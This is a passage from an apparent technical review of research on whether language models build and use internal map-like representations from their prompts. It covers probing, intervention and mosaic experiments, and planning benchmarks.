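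Balcells and colleagues gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Linear probes could read the belief states from the models' hidden states, with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99 depending on the model and process. The probes often scored surprisingly well even on sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before. But for most processes they scored higher on the original sequences, and the advantage tended to be larger where the theory predicted it would be. When the researchers changed the belief states encoded for the last ten letters, the models' predictions moved towards those the new beliefs implied. Inserting random beliefs did not produce this shift.

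These results suggest that language models can track more than single steps, though they may do so by remembering longer runs of letters. The models typically predicted about as well as a method that used only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the belief states influenced anything beyond the next letter, and they chose processes that the models could predict well.

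## Can a model use a map it has formed in its prompt?

Language models often fail to use a layout they have learned from a walk for any task other than continuing the walk. In one set of tests, the hidden states of four open models reflected a grid of words, but the models did little better than guessing when they had to move two steps across it. Worked examples on other grids help, most clearly in newer closed models. In smaller models, much of the improvement comes from ruling out wrong answers, which requires no map.

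### Inert and deployable representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable for a prompt if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert otherwise. They call it flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it, for example to name a detour after reading a description of a walk.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues used a vector to shift a model's predictions from a ring to a grid, which suggests that the model can use some information about the graph to predict the next word. This result is not evidence that it can use that information for other tasks.

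Models also form inert representations in tasks other than graph tracing. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models that complete sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were and which open bracket the model had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when attention to the bracket that needed closing was blocked. A representation can also be inert in early layers and active in later ones. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could decode a model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise in the early layers, but the estimate affected the output only past the network's midpoint.

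### Moving the walk to the user's message

Lepori and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion. They used grids of 16 and 25 words, and lines of the same sizes, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. In one version of the first experiment, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, followed by a few marker tokens, and the model had to begin its reply with the next word.

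For each model, layout and version, Lepori and colleagues chose the prompt length at which the hidden states best matched the layout. They then tested 1,000 random placements of the words. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when continuing their own text but struggled when the walk was in the user's message. The layout was at least as clear when the walk was in the user's message, so a worse map could not explain the drop. Longer prompts did not help. They conclude that the representations were largely inert.

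Copying is another possible explanation. If the model's own text ends on "apple", an induction head can immediately look up what followed "apple" earlier. If the walk is in the user's message, the model makes its prediction at a marker token, so it first has to identify the last word of the walk and then look up what followed that word earlier. The extra step makes the task harder even for a model that never uses the grid.

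### Two steps down

The second experiment, called adaptive world modelling, requires more than recalling a single step. The prompt contains a walk, then several pairs of words that illustrate a rule, such as moving two places down the grid. The model has to apply the rule to a new word. The prompt never shows the grid or states the rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the positions of the words in each pair.

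Lepori and colleagues also tried a one-step rule on every layout. On the 5×5 grid, they added a rule that moved two places in one direction and one in the other. The models struggled throughout, and their best results on the grids were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the 4×4 grid.

Simple strategies come close to this score. For the one-step rule, a model could pick any word that appeared next to the given word in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculate that this would be right 33.3% of the time on the 4×4 grid, 31.2% on the 5×5 grid, 53.3% on the 16-word line and 52.1% on the 25-word line.

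The two-step rule on the 4×4 grid allows a different shortcut, which is to guess among the words that haven't yet appeared in the prompt. With the places numbered 1 to 16, row by row, moving two rows down adds 8, so the possible pairs run from 1→9 to 8→16, and each place appears in exactly one pair. The prompt shows six of the eight pairs. If the remaining pairs are 7→15 and 8→16 and the question is about 7, the only other unused words are those at 8, 15 and 16. A model that guesses among these three will be right a third of the time, without knowing where any word is on the grid.

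To check whether the rule itself was too hard, the researchers listed each word with its coordinates instead of giving a walk. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid. These models could infer the rule and apply it when the prompt stated the layout. Qin and colleagues likewise found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could combine relations that the prompt stated in words.

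Lepori and colleagues then compared the hidden states for the same words in the walk and in the pairs that illustrated the rule. Normalised Dirichlet energy was higher in the pairs, so the layout was less clear where the model had to use it. They interpret this as a failure to carry the map over to the new task. Simple blending would also produce this result, because the words in the pairs no longer stand next to their neighbours on the grid.

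Several changes to the prompt did not help. Gemma 3 27B did about as badly when the walk was longer or when the whole task was in the user's message. Models also did poorly on the 5×5 grid when the prompt contained three rounds of walks and examples with the same words in the same places.

Lepori and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states in these experiments. They inferred that the map was inert because its layout was clear but the model's answers were poor. A model could still use the map a little, or in a way that often fails, so the results are stronger evidence that the model reuses the map unreliably than that the map has no causal role.

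### Why written reasoning might help

A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order, which may make a map hard to use. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out that shallower layers cannot use representations built in deeper ones. If a layout first becomes clear in layer 26 of a 32-layer model, the model has only six layers left to combine it with a rule. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because each written word enters the model again at the first layer.

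Lepori and colleagues therefore tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, four reasoning models from 2025 that write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, so the difficulty was again in recovering the layout from the walk or using it afterwards.

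The researchers could not examine the Gemini models' hidden states, so they asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk. They counted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size as correct, even if it put the words in the wrong places. The models usually passed this test. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their accuracy on the two-step task but did not make it perfect.

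All the reasoning models except Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the next word of a walk well, especially on grids. They could follow single links on the same layouts where they failed to apply the new rule. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens usually lowered its accuracy, but switching reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised accuracy considerably. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may have been able to use its hidden states directly when it did not write out faulty steps.

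### Demonstrations from other grids

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found that models do better if they first see the same kind of task solved on other grids. Each demonstration contained a walk, pairs illustrating the two-step rule, and a question with its answer. The words were names of fruit, and their positions changed with every demonstration. "Lime" might be in a corner in one and in the centre in the next, so the model could not copy an answer from an earlier grid.

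The researchers used five layouts: three rectangular grids, a grid with triangular links, and a torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges join up. Each walk was only 48 to 80 words long. They left out questions whose answer appeared exactly two words before or after the given word in the walk, because a model could have copied those answers.

In nine models from seven families, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, then levelled off. It also rose when the demonstrations used a different layout from the question, such as a torus when the question was about an ordinary grid. Complete demonstrations helped most, followed by those with only the rule pairs, those with random answers, and those with only walks.

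Much of this improvement came from elimination. On the 4×4 grid, the examples and the question again left only three possible answers, and

accuracy = P(choosing one of the three) × P(being right, given that choice).

A model that picks any of the 16 words at random scores 3/16 × 1/3, or about 6%. If it learns from demonstrations only to avoid words already used, its accuracy rises to 33% without using the layout.

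Matsutani and colleagues tested whether models use the layout by shuffling the order of the words in the final walk, which removes the information about neighbours. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters remained almost as accurate, so they had made little use of the layout. Demonstrations improved the models' choices among the three remaining words, but the gain was modest in the smallest models.

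The results were clearer for three newer closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the walk made all three models clearly less accurate, so elimination alone could not explain their improvement. The researchers switched reasoning off in GPT-6.1-Terra and Qwen3.7-Plus, set it to "low" in Gemini-3.8-Flash and limited answers to 16 tokens. These models could therefore use information from the walk with little or no written reasoning. The experiment does not show whether longer reasoning would let them solve the task without demonstrations.

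Demonstrations also made open models more accurate at web navigation, choosing legal Othello moves and solving ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule for transforming coloured grids. These tests measured only performance, so they do not show that the models formed or used a map.

### The same geometry in different directions

To see what had changed inside the open models, Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe to place each word in a space with two dimensions, or four for the torus. If zᵤ and zᵥ are the positions of two words, the probe estimates the probability that they are neighbours as

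p = σ(β − ‖zᵤ − zᵥ‖²),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant learned in training. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of words that are not neighbours. Guessing scores 0.5.

In layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, the probe scored 0.78 on the 4×4 grid without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. Normalised Dirichlet energy and the relative distances between the words also barely changed. By these measures, the demonstrations did not improve the model's map.

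The map had moved to different directions in the hidden state. Researchers can describe the directions a probe reads as a subspace, such as a plane within the full space. If Π and Π′ are the matrices that project hidden states onto two subspaces with r dimensions each, their overlap is

overlap = tr(ΠΠ′) / r,

where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the overlap between the subspaces for 0 and 16 demonstrations was 0.19, compared with 0.88 between those for 16 and 32. The move was smaller in early layers, with an overlap of 0.75 between 0 and 16 demonstrations in layer 4.

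A probe trained on prompts without demonstrations could still partly recover the layout from prompts with 16 demonstrations. It scored 0.66 in the last layer, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on prompts with 16 demonstrations. The directions the first probe had learned therefore still carried some information about the grid.

RSA cannot detect whether a model has stored the same map in different dimensions of its hidden states. Suppose a model stores each town's coordinates in the first two numbers of its hidden states, and a later attention head reads only those two. If a different prompt puts the same coordinates in the third and fourth numbers, the distances between the towns' hidden states stay the same and so does the RSA score, but the head no longer receives the map. Two prompts can therefore produce maps with the same RSA score but very different effects on the answer. Training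 a probe on the hidden states from one prompt and testing it on those from the other would reveal the change.

### Erasing the map

Matsutani and colleagues intervened by removing each word's position in the probe's subspace:

h ← h − Π(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the average hidden state over all the words. They then trained a new probe on what remained and removed its subspace too, for 20 rounds in all. As a control, they removed random directions outside the probe's subspace, making changes of the same size. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid. The percentages are converted from average changes in log probability.

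| Measure | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC, layer 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Probe AUROC, layer 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Fall in the correct answer's probability, map erased | 11% | 10% |
| Fall in the correct answer's probability, random directions erased | 20% | 5% |

Erasing the map did less damage than erasing random directions when the prompt had no demonstrations, but more when it had 16. The researchers also measured each loss as a share of the answer's original probability and subtracted the random loss from the map loss. The average difference rose from −0.49 without demonstrations to 1.25 with 16. An answer cannot lose more than 100% of its probability, so a difference of 1.25 means that random erasure on average raised the correct answer's probability. This measure is sensitive to answers that started with a very low probability.

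Across the three Qwen3 models and five layouts, demonstrations increased the harm from erasing the map relative to random erasure in all 15 comparisons, 12 of them significantly. Matsutani and colleagues take this as causal evidence that demonstrations make models rely more on the map. But much of the relative increase came from random erasure becoming less harmful, which happened in all 15 cases, while erasing the map became more harmful in only eight. Erasing the map did more damage than random erasure in one of the 15 cases without demonstrations and in nine with 16 demonstrations.

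The erasure was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe could still decode the layout from layer 20 with an AUROC of about 0.7, so the models may have used the remaining information. As in Ransome's experiment, random directions are a limited control because the erased subspace may also help the models distinguish words.

Besides moving the map into a new subspace, demonstrations made its layout clearer in the pairs that illustrated the rule, where Lepori and colleagues had found it degraded. In the middle and later layers, the models also attended relatively more to the walk when producing the answer. Either change could help a model use the map, so the move to a new subspace may accompany better use without causing it. Researchers could test this by moving the map there without demonstrations and checking whether accuracy rises. The test would be most informative in a model that loses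 accuracy when the walk is shuffled, as the three closed models did, but it would require access to the model's hidden states.

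## Is the stored structure a coordinate map or a set of links?

Experiments have found both coordinate maps and sets of links. Small transformers trained on random walks through grids store something close to coordinates. Large language models that read a few stated relations mostly store each relation separately and combine them when a question requires it, although some of their answers suggest that they also work out positions as they read. A model that stores coordinates can relate any two places directly, whereas one that stores links has to follow them one at a time.

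### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model reads that the bakery is one block east of the station, the bank is one block south of the bakery, and the café is one block west of the bank. It could update a position with each sentence, as an animal does in path integration, and work out that the café is one block south of the station before anyone asks. Qin and colleagues call this prospective composition. It could instead store the three statements as links and combine them only when a question requires it, which they call retrospective composition.

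RSA can help separate the two hypotheses if straight-line distances and numbers of links differ. The station and the café are one block apart on the map but three links apart in the text. Across all six pairs of places, the rank correlation between straight-line distance and number of links is only 0.45.

However, a set of links does not imply any particular distances. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe two ways for a network to store a graph in its weights. In associative memory, the score for place v as a neighbour of place u is

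score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where Φ gives each place an arbitrary vector and the matrix W records the links. RSA on these vectors would find no layout. In geometric memory, the score is simply Φ(u) · Φ(v), so the vectors themselves have to reflect the graph. When the graph is in the prompt, attention can blur this distinction. As in graph tracing, blending each word with its neighbours can produce a layout from links alone.

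Interventions give a clearer test. After the model has read all three sentences, a researcher could edit the hidden states for the first one so that the bakery lies west of the station. If the model has already computed the café's position, it should still place the café one block south of the station. If it follows the links, it should place the café two blocks west and one block south of the station.

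### Small models trained on grids

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on 4×4 grids. The text alternated between place names and directions, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The two-letter names changed with every grid, so the model had to infer each name's location from the prompt.

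The first model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The second read a walk that visited every place exactly once, then had to give the shortest path between two places. The third was a copy of the second, trained further on the same task but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in the prompt.

A linear probe recovered the places' coordinates from the random-walk model, with R² rising from 0.15 in layer 1 to about 0.93 in layer 8. The probe's two axes were almost perpendicular. By the last two layers, clusters of places that allowed the same moves had replaced the map, with all four central places in one cluster.

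Baumgartner and colleagues then tested at which layer the model stopped relying on the list of directions. They used loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the last step leads back to "aa" along a link that the prompt has not yet shown. They set the hidden states of every direction word except the last to zero at the input to a chosen layer. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards, because the model had by then moved the relevant information out of the direction words. In the two shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually, and the models relied on the direction words throughout their 12 layers.

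Coordinates would explain the sudden recovery, but links might too. The hidden state at "cc" could record only that "cc" is west of "bb", and later layers could combine several such records. The probe is better evidence for coordinates, although Baumgartner and colleagues did not shift a place's coordinates to test whether the model's answers changed to match. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model trained on random walks keeps a running estimate of its position instead of recomputing it from the full list of moves.

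The random-walk model also transferred well to larger grids, as the table shows.

| Model | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | Next step on a 5×5 grid | 98.3% |
| Random walks | Return to the start after visiting every place | 100% |
| Shortest paths, complete walks | Familiar task on a 4×4 grid | 100% |
| Shortest paths, complete walks | Prompts with walks of any other length | 0% |
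| Shortest paths, complete walks | Straight path across a 5×5 grid | 3.6% |
| Shortest paths, random walks added | Familiar task on a 4×4 grid | over 97% |
| Shortest paths, random walks added | Straight path across a 5×5 grid | 78% |
| Shortest paths, random walks added | All paths on a 5×5 grid | 42.2% |
| Shortest paths, random walks added | Paths of more than six steps | 28.6% |
| Shortest paths, random walks added | All paths on a 6×6 grid | 17.4% |

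These scores are not directly comparable, because naming one legal step is easier than giving a whole shortest path. Besides the type of walk, the models also differed in what they were trained to predict. The random-walk model was trained to predict every step of the walk, and the other two only the path. The third model was given random walks in its prompt and still relied on the direction words, so seeing such walks was not enough to change its method. Having to predict each step may matter more.

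Baumgartner and colleagues argue that the random-walk model uses its map only after it has read enough of the walk. Its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% after about 11, and recovered to over 96% after 30. They think it starts with a simple rule of going back the way it came. That move is always legal, and the model's bias toward it was strongest on short walks. But the bias was only 0.114 in the model's raw scores, which makes reversing about 12% more likely than a typical legal alternative, so the rule can explain only a small part of the early accuracy.

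### Objects described in a sentence

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B, a general language model. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. In a small subspace found with PCA, opposite relations pointed in roughly opposite directions.

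They also added the average vectors for two directions, such as "above" and "right", and compared the sum with the average vector for the matching diagonal. Over the four diagonals, the angle between the sum and the diagonal vector averaged 6 degrees within the subspace and 67 degrees in the full hidden states, so the relations combine by addition only in the few dimensions that PCA selected.

To test whether the model used these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the final hidden state and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front of" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that cannot explain why "behind", a single word, had the lowest rate.

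These results are weak evidence for a coordinate map. Each sentence related only two objects, and with a single link, a coordinate map and a set of links predict the same results. The sentences stated the diagonal relations, so the model never had to combine two statements to work them out. The steering may also have made a word such as "above" more likely without changing any object's represented position. A stronger test would use descriptions of three or more objects and include a question about a pair that no sentence had related.

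A model can also use a grid unrelated to space. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B short texts that stated several facts about several people, such as their birthplaces and current homes. They found a plane in which the hidden states for the answers formed a grid. One axis followed the order in which the text introduced the people, and the other followed the order of the relations.

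When researchers moved the hidden state for "Berlin" around this plane, the model favoured "Berlin" most strongly in the cell for the right person and relation. The grid was an index of links, such as the second person's current home, and its layout did not depend on where Berlin is. A decodable grid with a causal effect therefore establishes a coordinate map only if its axes also match positions.

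### Splicing one prompt into another

Qin and colleagues tested the two hypotheses in 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their 14 settings covered family trees, orderings (such as age, height or compass direction), genes or neurons that activate or inhibit one another, and equivalence. Each prompt stated two relations among three items and asked about a relation that followed from them. Models large enough to solve these problems did about as well with made-up three-letter names as with familiar ones.

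The researchers call their method a mosaic experiment. They record the model's hidden states for every token in every layer as it reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They do the same for "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." They then copy the first recording, but replace the hidden states for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve". They hold this mosaic fixed while the model answers a question. The answer shows what the model can retrieve from the mosaic, so the method does not need a separately trained probe.

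If the model had stored "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, it should have named Daisy as Eve's mother, but it named Alice. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family.

These answers rule out two simpler ways of storing the text. If the model had stored only the order of the words, the mosaic would have read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which does not connect Eve to Carol. Storing two mother–daughter pairs joined only by the name "Beth" would not have connected them either. The model must also have recorded that the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second are the same person.

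The mosaic still contained Beth, because her name in the second sentence kept its original hidden states. When asked for Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve. In other tests, swapping the position signals attached to Alice and Beth barely changed the answers, so the roles were not just positions in the word order.

### Adding a role to a name

If the model represents names and roles separately, it may combine them by addition:

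h(name, role) ≈ n(name) + r(role).

Here h stands for the hidden states at a name, n depends only on the name, and r depends only on the role. To test this, Qin and colleagues took Daisy's hidden states from one prompt in which she was the granddaughter and another in which she was the grandmother. Subtracting one from the other cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles:

δ = h(Daisy, granddaughter) − h(Daisy, grandmother).

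When researchers added δ to Alice's hidden states and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged roles, although δ came from a prompt about other people.

This worked in most settings and models. All the exceptions were in ordering problems, and the three examples Qin and colleagues list are the spatial ones: east–west, north–south and ahead–behind. They suspect that tokens after each name kept copies of the old role, which then conflicted with the new one. The equivalence problems could not test the idea, because swapping the first and last items leaves "equal to" unchanged.

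Addition does not show whether the model stores coordinates or links, because the role vector r could equally represent a node in a graph or a position in a family tree.

### When does the model combine two relations?

To distinguish between the hypotheses, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the first relation. In the original prompt, Alice has daughter Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, so Alice is Carol's grandmother. In the other, Alice has *mother* Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, so Alice and Carol are sisters. They replaced the original prompt's hidden states, from the second "has daughter" up to "Carol", with those from the other prompt.

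Both prompts state that Carol is Beth's daughter. If these hidden states contain only that link, replacing them should not change the model's answer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. If they contain Carol's position relative to Alice, the model should instead answer that the two are sisters. In most settings and models, the answers matched the prediction for links.

The clearest exceptions came from family trees. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two prompts in Gemma-3-27B, two of the four reported answers matched the prompt that had supplied Carol's hidden states. One explanation is that those hidden states included an extra copy of the first link. But the splice also disrupted the model's answer about whether Beth was Carol's mother, a fact stated in both prompts.

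Positions would explain this. Suppose the model numbers the generations from Alice, who is at 0. Carol's hidden states came from the prompt in which she is Alice's granddaughter, so they place her at 2. Beth's came from the prompt in which she is Alice's mother, so they place her at −1. The mosaic therefore puts Beth and Carol three generations apart, too far for a mother and daughter.

The remaining answer about the same mosaic still followed the links, so the model seems to have both kinds of information. Qin and colleagues do not know why it uses one or the other. In Llama-3.1-70B, PCA plots showed that the hidden states at the second relation word depended on both relations, while those at the final name depended mainly on the latest relation. Some ordering problems produced similar exceptions, but those results are hard to interpret because the models did not reliably recognise when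 a prompt left the answer open.

### False memories in one direction

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that binds names to roles has to find Beth's role, move to the mother's role and retrieve the name bound to it. Qin and colleagues therefore expected two sets of key–value pairs in the model's attention, one with keys that identify names and values that supply their roles, and another with the reverse.

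They tested the order of these steps by averaging keys or values over many prompts with different names, which removes information about any particular name. The model still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but failed when this arrangement was reversed. In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough to answer the family-tree questions, though at some stages the discarded pairs were also enough.

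The researchers then replaced the values that supplied Alice's name with values for Daisy. The model still named Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but it named Daisy when asked for Beth's mother, so no single family tree fits both answers.

This shows that the model uses separate look-ups to find a role from a name and a name from a role. It is weaker evidence against coordinates, because a model could attach names to positions in the same way. But with yes-or-no questions, which don't require the model to retrieve a name, editing Alice's keys changed the answers in both directions. In some ordering problems the edits had unexpected effects, perhaps because other pairs contained copies of the same information.

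### Why do the findings differ?

Training is probably part of the explanation. Baumgartner and colleagues trained their random-walk model on a million grids of the same shape, with only the names changing. The model could store the grid's layout in its weights and use the prompt only to work out which name belonged where. General language models are not trained so heavily on a single layout.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that long training on fixed links can produce geometry. They used graphs in which many separate paths lead out from a centre. The model learned the individual links and, for some of the paths, the first step from the centre towards the far end. It could then name the first step on the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Nodes on the same path had similar vectors, even when the training data contained only single links. When the graph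 is given in the prompt instead, transformers trained to predict the next token fail on much smaller versions of the task.

In the smallest graphs tested, associative memory could form within two training steps, while geometric memory took about 100. This fits the idea that models first store links and then develop coordinates with more training. However, a model reading a prompt does not update its weights and may use a different process.

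*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) gives behavioural evidence for the same idea. It describes transformers trained on comparisons between neighbouring items in an ordered list. When the models learned these comparisons in their weights, they showed the symbolic distance effect, also found in people and animals, in which items are easier to compare when they are further apart in the order. Storing items as positions on a line would produce this effect, whereas following links between them would tend to produce the reverse, because distant items require more steps.

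Varied training data may explain why models separate roles from names. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA and ABB. Replacing one role vector with another changed the answer as predicted in 5% of cases with 100 tokens and two rules, and in 95% with ten rules. Even networks without attention learned to separate roles from tokens, so the transformer's design was not essential.

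The tasks also differ in how useful coordinates would be. With three items and two links, a model has to combine at most two relations. On a 4×4 grid, two places can be six steps apart, and many routes lead to the same place. A grid also suits coordinates because east then north leads to the same place as north then east. Order matters in family relations, since a woman's daughter's mother is the woman herself, but her mother's daughter may be her sister. So it is surprising that the clearest signs of positions in the work of Qin and colleagues came from family trees. Their spatial problems used only one axis at a time, so they did not test a two-dimensional map.

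Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, since the model with the clearest coordinates was smaller than any Qin and colleagues tested. But neither study trained models of different sizes on the same data and tested each model on both tasks.

### Does a set of links count as a cognitive map?

A set of links, or graph, does not count as a cognitive map by O'Keefe and Nadel's standard, because their map has Euclidean distances. *Metric information in cognitive maps* (2023) uses a broader definition, in which a map is any representation that combines separate routes so that new ones can be inferred. This definition includes both coordinate maps and graphs.

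People's cognitive maps may also consist largely of links. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore an unfamiliar environment freely, then asked them to find targets in it. People mostly took routes and detours they had not travelled while exploring. When several routes passed through the same number of places, they usually chose the shortest. Chrastil and Warren conclude that people learn a graph whose links are labelled with local distance information.

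The labels on the links determine what the model can work out. If the links in the town example record only which places are neighbours, the model can tell that the café is three links from the station but not that it is one block south. If they also record directions and lengths, the model can get the answer by adding the steps east, south and west. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (2021) points out that as the labels become more accurate, a graph can support some tasks, such as pointing to an unseen object, as well as a Euclidean map does. Behaviour on those tasks could not then distinguish a graph from a map.

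The links that Qin and colleagues found have labels such as "has daughter", and the models combined them to infer relations that the prompt did not state. The links therefore meet the definition of a cognitive map as a representation that supports new inferences, and the mosaic experiments show that the models use them. But the maps were very small, and each extra link adds another step. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models and written reasoning may help by giving the model more room to search the graph.

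## Does map-like structure support planning?

The best language models of 2026 can plan, and on some tests they match software built for planning. Showing that they plan by using an internal map is harder, and showing that this map is the one found by RSA or a probe is harder still. A model could instead write out its map in words or follow a procedure that needs no map. Lepori and colleagues found that a layout can be visible in a model's hidden states even when the model largely fails to use it.

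### Planning tests from 2023

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, on tasks adapted from experiments on human learning and navigation. Each prompt described one of six graphs, often as rooms joined by doors but sometimes using friendships or objects instead. In the simplest graph, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The model must choose which room to enter from the lobby.

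Other prompts then changed part of this world. In one, the chest in room 5 now held $100, so room 1 became the better choice. In another, the chests stayed the same, but room 3 now led to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. A model that remembered only that room 2 was the better choice would fail both times. Further prompts opened a shortcut or blocked a door, as Tolman had done with his rats. The table shows GPT-4's average scores over the graphs and versions.

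| Task | GPT-4's average score (2023) |
|---|---|
| Find a path of one step | 0.99 |
| Find a path of two steps | 0.82 |
| Find a path of three steps | 0.55 |
| Choose again after a reward changes | 0.67 |
| Choose again after links change | 0.60 |
| Take a new shortcut | 0.56 |
| Find a detour | 0.55 |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that guesses between two rooms is right half the time. Performance was worst on graphs made of dense clusters. At the least random setting, GPT-4 failed all 30 times it was asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, and its success rate was no higher than 10% at any other setting. The models invented links, took needlessly long routes or went round in loops. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans included a link that did not exist.

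Momennejad and colleagues suggested that the models lacked cognitive maps, although the models could usually list which rooms were connected when asked. They therefore had access to the links but failed to combine them into a route. The number of rooms was not the main obstacle, since the models did worse on a tree of 7 rooms than on 12 rooms in parallel lines, where the prompt already contained every route.

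*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recognise a place they had returned to. In one example, you start at an apple, go up to a banana, right to an orange, down to a grape and then left. The model must answer that you find the apple, although the text has not described the step from the grape to the apple. The tests used square, triangular and hexagonal grids, rings and trees, and the prompts told the models to answer without explanation.

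After eight steps on a 3×3 square grid, GPT-4 was right 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On a hexagonal grid it did worse than guessing. In a statistical analysis of 6,100 answers, each extra step reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 29%, and using a hexagonal grid instead of a square one reduced them by about 90%. The number of links in the whole map made no measurable difference.

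Yamada and colleagues suggest that square grids were easier because the training text contains many tables, descriptions of city streets and programming problems about mazes. A general method for tracking position should depend less on the shape of the grid. GPT-4 also did better when the prompt revealed each object along the way than when it gave the whole map first.

### What newer models can do

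These scores are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several generations of models on 360 new problems based on an international planning competition. In some problems, the model has to restack blocks, and in others it has to deliver packages by truck between cities. The prompt states the available actions and their effects in a formal language, and a program checks every step of the model's plan. The models could not use tools.

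Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems than earlier tests of language models, with up to 477 blocks compared with at most five in a common test. For comparison, they ran classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions, for up to 30 minutes per problem. They also replaced every meaningful name with a random string to see how much the models relied on familiar words.

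| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. On the four kinds it never recognised, it failed on only 7 of the 141 problems it had solved with the original names.

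These results show that language models can plan, but not that they use a map to do it. In the block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works and doesn't require comparing alternative routes. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a maze, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the best classical planner solved 22.

Results on other tasks vary widely, even for the same model. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 difficult problems in each of two planning domains, while two classical planners with a five-minute limit solved between 15% and 65%. But in *Thinking on Maps* (2025), where models had to explore a map before answering questions about it, GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was generally below 50%. This may be because the planning problems included a complete description, whereas models exploring a map had to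 build one from partial views.

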